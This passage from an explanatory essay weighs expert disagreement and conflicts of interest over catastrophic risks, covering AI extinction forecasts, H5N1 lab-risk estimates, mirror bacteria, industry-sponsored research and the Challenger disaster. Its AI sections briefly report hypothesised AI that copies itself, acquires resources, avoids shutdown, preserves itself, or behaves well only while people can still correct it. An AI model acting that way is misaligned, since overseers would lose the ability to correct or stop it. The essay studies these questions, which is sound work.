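The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. The crux that would do most to bring the groups together was whether METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In Rosenberg and colleagues' example, a sceptic starts at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%. If testers found such an AI, the sceptic would move to 0.22% and the concerned participant to 30.5%, which would leave them further apart. If testers didn't, the concerned participant would fall to 19.4%. Allowing for both possibilities,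 the expected gap shrinks by only about one percentage point.

The sceptics' median estimate would rise only to 1.3% even if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. The concerned group put more weight on theory. Their median would fall from 25% to 2% if there were a theoretical solution to the problem of making AI pursue human aims and most people who had studied it carefully agreed that it should work. The sceptics' median wouldn't change. Participants expected AI success on new mathematical problems to widen the gap between the groups slightly, so AI's mathematical results in 2026 have probably not settled the argument.

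If three of five named AI safety researchers halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because participants would assume the change reflected important new information. That is sensible, but it means an outsider shouldn't count the concerned group as 11 independent judges.

The two groups agreed on more than was apparent from their headline estimates. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause severe harm, such as extinction or a collapse in human wellbeing, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median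 sceptic expected this by 2450.

The two groups based those dates on different views of how the world works. The sceptics started from the observation that it usually changes slowly. The concerned group gave more weight to the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived, and was also more willing to trust arguments with many steps. Far more cases support the sceptics' starting point, but most of them don't involve anything like a new intelligent species.

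The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how far apart experts in general are. The reasons for the gap are more informative, and other researchers have found something similar. *Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the arguments that optimists and pessimists made on Lex Fridman's podcast. It attributes the conflict mostly to different forecasts and theories of cause and effect, and less to moral disagreement. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, typical estimates of harm were fairly close, but experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

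Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that their own method could not, but its record so far is modest. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had tried it reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Do the sceptics know the arguments?

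Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests a simpler explanation: many people who dismiss the danger haven't encountered the arguments for it. The experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn them off, and that the catastrophic risks were exaggerated. Those who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

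The least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. One such idea is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to require the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. Only 21% of respondents knew the concept well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard the name. Another is scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among respondents familiar with it, 15% agreed that people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

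These figures don't show that learning the concepts makes people worried. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of 0.23 with rejecting the claim that the risks are overstated, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already fear AI are also more likely to enter the field and to read about AI's dangers. Field randomly assigned respondents one of four short texts, three of them warnings about technology, and found no clear effect on their views.

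The sample is also a problem. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% responded, of whom 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If everyone who didn't reply disagreed, the true share among those invited would be about 8%, and if they all agreed, about 98%. Neither extreme is likely, but the survey alone can't rule out much in between. Most of the safety researchers who answered came from the fellowship programme in which Field did the work.

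The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had spent weeks on the arguments and still gave a median of 0.12%. Unfamiliarity with the arguments is therefore a good reason to discount a particular expert, but not scepticism in general. An outsider can ask a sceptic to explain the argument she rejects, and can just as fairly ask a worried expert how current systems work, since the most concerned respondents in Field's survey knew slightly less about standard machine learning.

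### Two specialists' cases in 2025

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a case for low risk in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the world because factories and institutions had to change before they could use it. They argue that businesses and governments will adopt AI slowly even if laboratories invent new methods quickly, especially where mistakes can kill. They also argue that people can keep control through audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access, and that a system that misunderstands what its owners want would fail at small jobs long before anyone gave it an important one. They think drastic attempts to restrict AI would concentrate power and leave society more fragile, which would count as a large cost of acting in the C/L formula.

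Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defend the opposite view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers build a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, without designing its goals or knowing what the numbers mean, and that a system trained this way will end up with goals its engineers didn't intend. If it were far more capable than people, it would take the resources they need to live, and they couldn't stop it. Nobody can say exactly how this would happen, but a beginner who can't predict a chess champion's moves can still predict who will win. They add that engineers usually learn from failures but couldn't learn from this one, because nobody would survive it.

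Both arguments depend heavily on whether people will get adequate warning from weaker systems. Narayanan and Kapoor expect problems to appear while they are small enough to fix. Yudkowsky and Soares think a system could behave well while people can still correct it and badly once they can't. Good behaviour by today's systems is evidence against a general tendency to misbehave, but it is much weaker evidence about how systems would behave if people could no longer control them.

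Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, which outsiders can check. In 2026, AI systems matched superforecasters on ForecastBench. That doesn't refute the prediction, but a clear AI lead on political questions would.

### Once in 33 billion years

Experts disagreed even more over experiments that make influenza strains more transmissible. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. In October 2014, the US government paused new funding for such work. Two critics of the research, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby, then published an estimate of the risk, and Fouchier published a reply.

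Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied the chance that a laboratory worker catches the virus by the chance that the infection then spreads around the world. American high-containment laboratories had recorded four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% a year. Simple models gave a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same method but obtained a risk about 40 million times lower:

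| For one laboratory | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an infection each year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1 million | 2,000 |
| Chance that an infection spreads widely | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% | 20,000 |
| Chance of a pandemic each year | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1 in 400 billion to 1 in 33 billion | 40 million |

Most of the gap comes from the chance of onward spread. Fouchier divided that chance by 100 because his staff were vaccinated and would take antiviral drugs, by another 100 because the centre would quarantine anyone exposed, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets.

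For the chance of infection, Fouchier started from the fact that none of the four infections involved a virus. He then divided by 10 for his laboratory's airtight cabinets and other precautions, by about 3 for vaccination and by 5 for drugs. (Lipsitch and Inglesby also had figures from one research institute, where staff had about a 1% chance of infection per year of full-time work. Against that rate, the gap on infection would be 100,000-fold and would be the larger part.)

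Lipsitch and Inglesby challenged most of these steps in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015). Seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years doesn't show that the rate is tiny, because there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none if the true rate were 0.15% a year. They called the factor of 10 for precautions and the factor of 100 for quarantine arbitrary. From clinical data, they estimated that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, not 100 times. Many of the workers behind the original infection rate had also been vaccinated or treated promptly, so Fouchier was counting some of the protection twice.

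Some of the arithmetic supports Fouchier. If we remove his factors for cabinets and quarantine and replace his 100 for vaccines and drugs with 8, his estimate of the risk rises 12,500-fold, to between 1 in 32 million and 1 in 2.7 million a year. That is still about 3,000 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, and they had themselves listed better containment and vaccination as reasons theirs might be too high.

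The most serious objection is that the safeguards would not affect some accidents. In three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, staff sent dangerous material out of high-containment laboratories because they thought it was harmless. Quarantine and vaccination in one laboratory do not protect people in another. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Fouchier's safeguards are irrelevant in this way, and that the yearly risk would then be Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of 1 in 10,000. The overall yearly risk would be at least 1 in 100,000, more than 300,000 times Fouchier's highest figure.

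That difference could decide whether to allow the research. Suppose it would save 100 lives a year and a pandemic would kill 17 million people. Stopping the research would lose those 100 lives, so C/L is 100 divided by 17 million, or about 1 in 170,000. The research should stop if the risk is 1 in 100,000, which is higher than C/L, and should clearly go ahead if the risk is 1 in 33 billion.

Lipsitch and Inglesby made a mistake too. They put the lower end of a pandemic's death toll at 2 million, but they assumed a world population of 7 billion, an infection rate of at least 24% and a death rate of at least 1% among those infected, which gives about 17 million. The mistake doesn't affect their estimate of the probability of a pandemic.

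A later assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the risk of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. That is somewhat lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, even though theirs covered only a single laboratory. But even Gryphon's lowest figure is more than 600,000 times the yearly risk that Fouchier calculated for one laboratory. Small yearly risks also add up. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories worldwide doing this kind of influenza research in 2017. On Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, 14 laboratories working for ten years would have a 1% to 13% chance of causing a pandemic.

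Fouchier was defending his own research, and he disclosed this along with a related patent. He was better placed to describe his laboratory's equipment and routines, while an epidemiologist was better placed to judge how an infection would spread outside it. Neither had special knowledge of how often a careful laboratory mislabels a sample. An outsider can accept Fouchier's description of the cabinets and still reject a factor of 100 that has no data behind it, without having to choose either side's final number.

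### Manufactured disagreement

If the public suspends judgement whenever experts disagree, anyone who can make them appear to disagree can delay action. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that made it look uncertain whether smoking causes cancer, even as the evidence grew. "Doubt is our product," a tobacco executive wrote in 1969. A small group of physicists later helped cast doubt on the evidence about acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming. They only had to persuade governments that these dangers were too improbable to justify action, or that it was better to wait.

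If a company would find a scientist to deny a danger whether or not the danger was real, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1, so an outsider should discount it. The scientist may still be sincere, because the company can look for someone who already holds the convenient view.

The philosophers Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner proposed criteria in 2015 for dissent that damages the search for knowledge. They considered it damaging if it met all four of these conditions:

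- Wrongly rejecting the claim under attack would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- The dissenters are unwilling to accept risks to producers, such as needless regulation, and accept risks to the public instead.
- The two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

Fouchier's letter probably meets the first condition, but it is hard to argue that it meets them all. His dissent was still useful, even if his final figure was far too low. He published each step of his calculation, so critics could replace the numbers they rejected, and his letter prompted a more detailed defence of the original estimate.

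Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann, also philosophers, object that nobody can reliably tell harmful dissent from legitimate dissent, and that trying to do so may silence critics who are right. The majority usually decides which standards count as established, and a correct minority may be challenging those standards. Worsnip cites John Stuart Mill's argument that a society is more likely to find the truth if some people are willing to challenge its accepted opinions.

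This objection is especially strong for catastrophic risks. Anyone who says that such a danger is small meets the first condition, because the consequences would be severe if they were wrong. The physicists who defended the Large Hadron Collider also met the fourth, since they stood to gain from the experiments while everyone else shared the risk. Yet they were very probably right. AI has few established standards for estimating the risk of extinction, so each side can accuse the other of violating them.

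Biddle and Leuschner's conditions are safer to use as reasons to look more closely at a dissenter's evidence than as grounds for excluding it. An outsider can give a dissenting expert's word less weight without wanting a journal to reject her paper, and can increase that weight again if she answers her critics.

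## How conflicts of interest change what expert testimony is worth

Fouchier disclosed his stake in the influenza experiments, but readers still had to decide how much to discount his testimony. They had to allow for the risk that his estimate was self-serving without losing what he knew about his own laboratory.

An expert has a conflict of interest if she stands to gain or lose from what others come to believe about the question. The US Institute of Medicine similarly defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgement (quoted in Fugh-Berman 2013, *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*).

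A conflict of interest is a fact about someone's situation, so an expert can have one without being biased or dishonest. A virologist whose laboratory will close if the government bans her experiments has a conflict whatever she says about the risk. If her estimates tend to be too low, she is also biased, even if she sincerely believes them. She is dishonest only if she privately thinks the risk is higher than she says. A retired colleague who once ran the same experiments, but whose income and reputation no longer depend on them, has little or no conflict. An outsider who dismisses everyone connected to a technology will lose much of the best-informed testimony about it.

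### How an interest affects a conclusion

In the simplest case, an expert with a conflict of interest knowingly misstates a risk, such as by telling a parliamentary committee that it is 1 in 10,000 when they believe it is 1 in 1,000. Daylian Cain's dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, cites considerable research suggesting that the bias is more often unintentional and unconscious, although most people think of conflicts of interest as deliberate corruption.

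Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein's *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997) describes an experiment in which students played the two sides in a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. The plaintiff wanted $100,000. Both sides read the same case file and could earn a bonus by accurately predicting what a real judge had awarded. When students knew their role before reading the file, the plaintiffs' predictions were about $18,500 higher than the defendants'. When they learned their role only afterwards, the gap was about $7,000. The students had a financial reason to be accurate, so their role had probably affected how they interpreted the evidence. An expert who joins a company before studying the risks of its product is like the students who knew their role from the start.

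Careful research can also favour its sponsor if the sponsor chooses the question. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) cites research that found that when drug companies pay for direct comparisons between rival statins, the results favour the sponsor's statin, even though the drugs can't all be better than one another. Similarly, a reactor company could commission an excellent study of burst pipes but none of floods.

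Sponsors and researchers can also leave results unpublished. Fugh-Berman cites an analysis of 546 drug trials, which found that researchers published 54% of government-funded trials within two years of completion but only 32% of trials funded entirely by industry. She suggests that researchers may be less likely to submit negative results from industry-funded trials.

Companies also choose whom to fund. A former drug company executive told Fugh-Berman that the industry benefits from supporting researchers whose views suit its marketing. A company may need only one such researcher, and one may be easy to find. Suppose a danger is real, and each of 20 honest scientists independently has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it isn't. The chance that at least one of them will reach that conclusion is 88%.

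Experts can have conflicts of interest that aren't financial. An expert may have built her reputation on a theory, or may dislike regulation or large companies enough to welcome evidence against them. *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines* repeats a warning that researchers whose careers depend on a theory will probably resist the conclusion that there was nothing in their field to discover. The warning also applies to people who study catastrophic risks, since a researcher whose grants and staff depend on a danger being serious would lose a great deal by finding it negligible.

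If we count every motive that could bias testimony as a conflict of interest, nearly every expert has one, and the term no longer helps anyone choose between experts. It is more useful to ask how much a particular expert would lose by changing her mind.

### Sponsored research on drugs, smoke and sweeteners

Most of the evidence comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* covers 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion overall. If 60% of other studies reached favourable conclusions, for example, about 80% of sponsored ones would. Only four papers had data on harms, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

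The usual checks for poor methods didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (concealing who receives which treatment) and about the same on the other checks, but their conclusions were less likely to match their results. Cochrane attributes the gap to industry bias, although some of it could arise because companies invest in the most promising products.

Differences can be much larger when the question is about harm. Doctors used to give many cancer patients drugs that work like erythropoietin, a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production. Laboratory scientists investigated whether the hormone could also trigger signals in cells that might help tumours grow. Fugh-Berman reports that 32 of 34 independent studies found such signals, while none of the ten researchers funded or employed by the manufacturers did. Chance can't plausibly explain this gap, but differences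 in the choice of cells and methods might.

Tobacco research is an even clearer example, because we now know that passive smoking is harmful. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998), Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the evidence. Of the 31 reviews by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 (13%) of the other 75. The reviews' quality, topic and peer-review status did not explain the difference.

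One might suspect that industry money simply attracts scientists who are relaxed about risk. Mandrioli and colleagues' study of 31 reviews on artificially sweetened drinks and body weight suggests otherwise, because some of the money came from competitors:

| Who paid for the review | Reviews with conclusions favourable to sweetened drinks |
|---|---|
| Artificial sweetener industry | 4 of 4 |
| Competitors (sugar and water industries) | 0 of 4 |
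| Other funders, or none disclosed | 15 of 23 |

The pattern was similar for authors' finances. Eighteen of the 22 reviews by authors with ties to the food industry had favourable conclusions, but only 1 of the 9 by authors without such ties did. (The paper's abstract says 4 of 9, which doesn't match its table.) The four unfavourable reviews by authors with industry ties were the four that competitors had funded. These are small numbers, and the researchers counted inconclusive reviews as favourable. Still, the results are hard to explain unless the source of the money mattered. Authors had not disclosed their ties in 13 of the 31 reviews, so a reader who relied on the disclosure statements would have missed many of them.

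Conflicts of interest don't always have a clear effect. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a review of medical treatment guidelines. Guidelines whose authors had conflicts were 26% more likely to recommend the product, but the margin of error ran from 7% less likely to 69% more likely.

### From drug trials to forecasts of catastrophe

The same mechanisms probably affect forecasts of catastrophe, since physicists and AI researchers also interpret evidence, choose questions and need employers. But the size of the effect is much harder to infer from other fields. Sponsorship made favourable conclusions 1.34 times as likely in drug and device studies, while tobacco ties made them about seven times as likely in reviews of passive smoking. With such a wide range, an outsider has no good way to estimate the effect for reactors or engineered pathogens.

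There is some reason to expect conflicts of interest to have a large effect on expert testimony about catastrophic technological risk. A drug trial produces measurements that limit what researchers can plausibly conclude. Reviewers of mixed evidence have more freedom, and forecasters of an unprecedented disaster have even more. Regulators who distrust a drug trial can also order another, but they can't test whether an engineered virus would cause a pandemic.

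On the other hand, tobacco companies ran a deliberate campaign to defend an established product, whereas many experts on catastrophic risk have interests on both sides. These experts would also be among the victims of a catastrophe. Unlike a tobacco executive, who can avoid cigarettes, a virologist can't count on avoiding a pandemic that her laboratory starts.

But self-preservation is a weak safeguard when a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose a virologist would want £500 to accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, and a ban on her experiments would cost her a £50,000 grant. If the experiments carry a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the grant matters 100 times as much to her as her own safety, even though the risk amounts to about 800,000 expected deaths. The two would matter equally to her only if the chance were about 1 in 100.

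### What happens when advisers disclose a conflict

Journals and governments often require experts to disclose conflicts of interest. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) tested whether disclosure protects the people who receive the advice. In the experiment, advisers examined jars of coins closely and suggested values to estimators, who saw each jar only briefly. Estimators and some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, while other advisers earned more when the estimates were too high.

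The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisers who shared the estimators' interest in accuracy suggested an average of $16.48, those with a hidden conflict suggested $20.16, and those whose conflict would be disclosed to the estimators suggested $24.16. Estimators earned $1.59 a round when the conflict was hidden and $1.25 when it was disclosed.

This experiment was flawed because people tended to undervalue the jars, which sometimes made inflated advice closer to the truth. The researchers therefore ran another experiment, in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average.

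| | Shared interest, disclosed | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $204,640 | $236,138 | $255,394 |
| Average estimate | $203,835 | $221,209 | $229,605 |
| Estimator's average pay per house | $1.86 | $1.37 | $0.87 |

When the conflict was disclosed, estimators discounted the advice by about $14,000 more than when it was hidden, but the advice was also about $19,000 higher. The resulting increase in their estimates was not statistically significant, but the fall in their pay was.

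Loewenstein, Cain and Sah (2011), in *The Limits of Transparency*, offer two explanations for why advisers give more biased advice after disclosing a conflict of interest. Advisers may exaggerate strategically because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or they may feel freer to mislead people who have been warned, an effect called moral licensing. The evidence for moral licensing is stronger. In a follow-up study, participants judged biased advice to be less unethical if the adviser had disclosed the conflict first.

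Listeners discount biased advice too little partly because of anchoring. Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure 50% too high or too low. They told some students that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The students' answers still moved towards the figure, and the warnings made no significant difference.

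Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In another experiment, advisers recommended one of two lotteries and stood to gain if people chose the worse one. Among people who received the bad recommendation, 52% followed it when the conflict was hidden and 81% when the adviser disclosed it. People told of the conflict trusted the advice less but felt awkward about implying that the adviser was corrupt. The effect was much weaker when they learned of the conflict privately from someone else. A minister may therefore do better to learn of an expert's financial interests from a briefing than from the expert in person.

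These experiments used small sums and mostly inexperienced listeners. Cain thinks disclosure probably helps people who regularly deal with advisers who have conflicts of interest, such as institutional investors and experienced lawyers, because they know how much to discount the advice. An official who hears from the same companies every month may learn to do this, but the public rarely can.

Disclosure works better when experts can avoid the conflict. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers helped people estimate the number of filled dots in a grid and could accept or refuse a payment scheme that rewarded overestimates. When the scheme would stay secret, 63% accepted it, compared with 33% when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, average advice fell from 62 dots too high to 8 dots too high, and the share of people who gave an accurate estimate rose from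 14% to 35%. When advisers had no choice about the conflict, disclosure again made their advice worse.

A government appointing a safety panel could use this result by announcing in advance that it will publish every member's funding. Some candidates might then give up a consultancy or decline to serve. Such an announcement would have helped less with the collider safety reviews, because few people understood the physics without having a stake in it.

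A second opinion can also help, but only under demanding conditions. Loewenstein and colleagues found that people discounted biased advice appropriately when the bias was obvious, they heard unbiased advice at the same time, and they knew which was which.

### The arithmetic of interested testimony

An outsider can use Bayes' rule to weigh testimony from an expert with a conflict of interest, rather than applying a vague discount. Suppose a technology initially has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and an expert paid to reassure the public would warn 20% of the time if the danger were real and 1% of the time if it were not.

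Her warning has a likelihood ratio of 20, so it raises the odds that a technology is dangerous from 1:19 to 20:19, or from a probability of 5% to about 51%. Her reassurance has a ratio of 80/99, or about 0.81, and lowers the probability only to about 4%. Among 2,000 such technologies, 100 would be dangerous. She would warn about 20 of those and 19 of the 1,900 safe ones, so about half her warnings would be correct. She would reassure the public about the other 1,961, including 80 dangerous ones.

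Her warning is a statement against interest, a claim that costs the speaker something if people believe it. American courts admit some second-hand testimony on this principle, because people seldom invent claims that harm themselves. The table compares her with the expert from the earlier example, who had no stake in the answer, and with two others:

| Expert | Warns if danger is real | Warns if it is not | 5% becomes, after a warning | 5% becomes, after reassurance |
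|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 80% | 10% | 30% | 1.2% |
| Paid to reassure | 20% | 1% | 51% | 4.1% |
| Paid to reassure, but may gain by warning | 28% | 11% | 12% | 4.1% |
| Paid to warn | 99% | 80% | 6% | 0.3% |

The third row assumes a 10% chance that the expert has a hidden reason to warn whatever she believes, such as a book contract or a job offer from a rival. She would then warn about many more safe technologies, so her warning would raise the probability only to 12%. The 51% result therefore depends on near certainty that she has no such reason.

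The last row describes someone whose grants depend on the danger being real. Her warnings are weak evidence of danger, but an outsider should be greatly reassured if she says there is nothing to worry about.

Suppose an outsider hears a company's expert reassure the public and a campaign group's expert warn it, and the two experts have the rates in the second and fourth rows. If they reached their views independently, the outsider can multiply their likelihood ratios, 80/99 and 99/80. The product is 1, so the probability stays at 5%. The outsider may still learn something from their arguments, especially from any point that one of them concedes.

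### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science* that looked like a statement against interest. Two of them wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology they were warning about.

The technology was mirror bacteria. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed, but living things generally use only one. They build DNA from right-handed sugars and proteins from left-handed amino acids, as Cara (2026) explains in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?*. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not detect a mirror bacterium, and the organisms that normally eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. The signatories thought scientists could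 build one within 10 to 30 years. They said nobody should try unless evidence emerged that mirror bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*.

Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been trying to create a mirror cell but changed course after studying the risks, Common Dreams reported. Another signatory, George Church, had co-written a book enthusiastic about mirror life, according to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, some signatories described themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who seldom call for bans.

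The signatories probably sacrificed less by issuing the warning than this suggests. Mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, so nobody was giving up a product or its profits. Adamala could use many of the same skills on ordinary synthetic cells, and a dramatic warning in a leading journal brings its signatories attention. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that the institute and the staff involved received no funding for the research, which makes a hidden payment less likely for them but not for the other signatories.

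The statement went against the interests of only a few of its 38 signatories. Immunologists and ecologists who had never planned to build a mirror cell gave up little by opposing one. Thomas Inglesby had criticised the influenza experiments ten years earlier, so an outsider could easily have predicted that he would sign. These signatories' knowledge still counts, but Adamala's signature is especially informative because she had a project to lose and changed her mind after examining the risks.

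Some of the replies came from scientists with a stake in related work. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is trying to build a mirror-image ribosome (the part of a cell that makes proteins). Writing in *Nature* in September 2025, Zhu (2025) pointed out that dozens of groups had studied mirror-image molecules for three decades, partly to develop medicines. He also suggested that mirror-image enzymes might break down plastics, Smithsonian Magazine reported. One would expect someone in his position to emphasise such benefits, but he also wrote that mirror-image molecules could themselves be toxic or become pollutants. That admission could lead to restrictions on his own field, so it deserves more weight than his list of benefits.

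Sven Klussmann, who founded a company to develop drugs from mirror-image molecules, said that "we should not restrict research too early", according to Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*. His interest makes his statement weak evidence that early restrictions would be a mistake, but it doesn't show that he is wrong.

Other critics mainly disputed the timing or the remedy. The sociologist John Evans and four colleagues accepted the possible dangers but wanted a series of decision points instead of a ban, according to *How to Safely Study “Mirror Life”* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025). Richard Robinson, a materials scientist, told Cara that researchers are nowhere near making a mirror bacterium and don't know whether one could survive outside the laboratory. Another of Cara's experts dismisses the threat because nobody has come close to making mirror life. The signatories had also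 said it was at least a decade away, so the long timeline is a reason to think there is time to prepare, but it doesn't show that mirror bacteria would be safe.

Later technical work gives outsiders evidence to weigh besides the experts' motives. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, from June 2026, points out that some natural bacteria have mirror-form amino acids in their outer coats and that the immune system can make antibodies against them. People would therefore not be completely defenceless, although the part of the immune response that relies on T cells would probably fail. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets*, from September, supports the fear that existing antibiotics would work less well against mirror bacteria. *Microbial Primer*, from October, concludes that many uncertainties remain and that scientists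 should avoid direct experiments. It suggests growing ordinary bacteria on mirror-image nutrients instead, which would show how a mirror bacterium might cope with ordinary nutrients without anyone making one.

The incentives have changed since 2024. Several American funders now refuse to pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The non-profit Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund sponsors meetings about the dangers and asked the National Academies to hold a workshop on them. A synthetic biologist who joins the warning today may lose nothing and could gain invitations or grants, so her signature would be weaker evidence than Adamala's was. If she depended on those funders, she would be speaking against her interest if she said publicly that mirror bacteria would be harmless.

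## What insiders know and what reaches the public

Conflicts of interest affect whether experts speak as well as what they say. The people who know most about a dangerous technology often work for the organisation that runs it, but the public usually hears from its managers. Outsiders can therefore confuse what the specialists know with what the managers believe or what the organisation says. Specialists may be wrong or may fail to convince their managers, and managers may accept a warning in private but deny it in public.

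### One in 100 or one in 100,000

On 28 January 1986 the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

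The record of earlier solid-fuel rockets contradicted the managers. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, found that 121 of nearly 2,900 had failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring the rate just below 1 in 100. Each Shuttle had two such rockets, so even a rate of 1 in 100 implied a risk of about 1 in 50 per flight. NASA officials replied that the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that success was nearly certain or that it ought to be.

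He also couldn't tell whether the managers believed their own figure. They might have exaggerated to protect NASA's funding, or been sincere and badly out of touch with their engineers. Either way, someone who heard only the official figure would not have known what the engineers thought.

The engineers disagreed among themselves too. Feynman collected these estimates of the chance that the Shuttle's main engines would cause a mission to fail:

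| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

The manufacturer's engineers gave an estimate about 33 times lower than Marshall's. They had a product to defend, but they also knew it well. The highest estimate of the risk wasn't necessarily the best, since no main engine destroyed a Shuttle in 135 flights. Advice to defer to the engineers is therefore incomplete, because their estimates can differ this much.

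### How damage became normal

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the segments of Challenger's boosters. The design was meant to keep hot gas from reaching the rings, but NASA found a damaged one after the second Shuttle flight, in 1981, and more after later flights. Each time a Shuttle returned safely with a damaged ring, engineers and managers analysed the damage, decided the risk was acceptable and flew again. They came to expect damage that they had once treated as a warning. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this "normalisation of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that the engineers and managers mostly followed NASA's procedures, so a search for rule-breakers would have missed the problem.

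Feynman describes one step in this process. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a ring to a depth of a third of its radius. A test had shown that a ring would not fail until it was cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". But the design called for no erosion. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, the bridge has no safety margin, even though it is still standing.

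Standards for the main engines slipped in a similar way. US aviation rules count a cracked turbine blade as a failure. When blades began to crack, NASA limited their running time to 1,375 seconds, even though inspectors had already found cracks in blades run for that long. Its officials also argued that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

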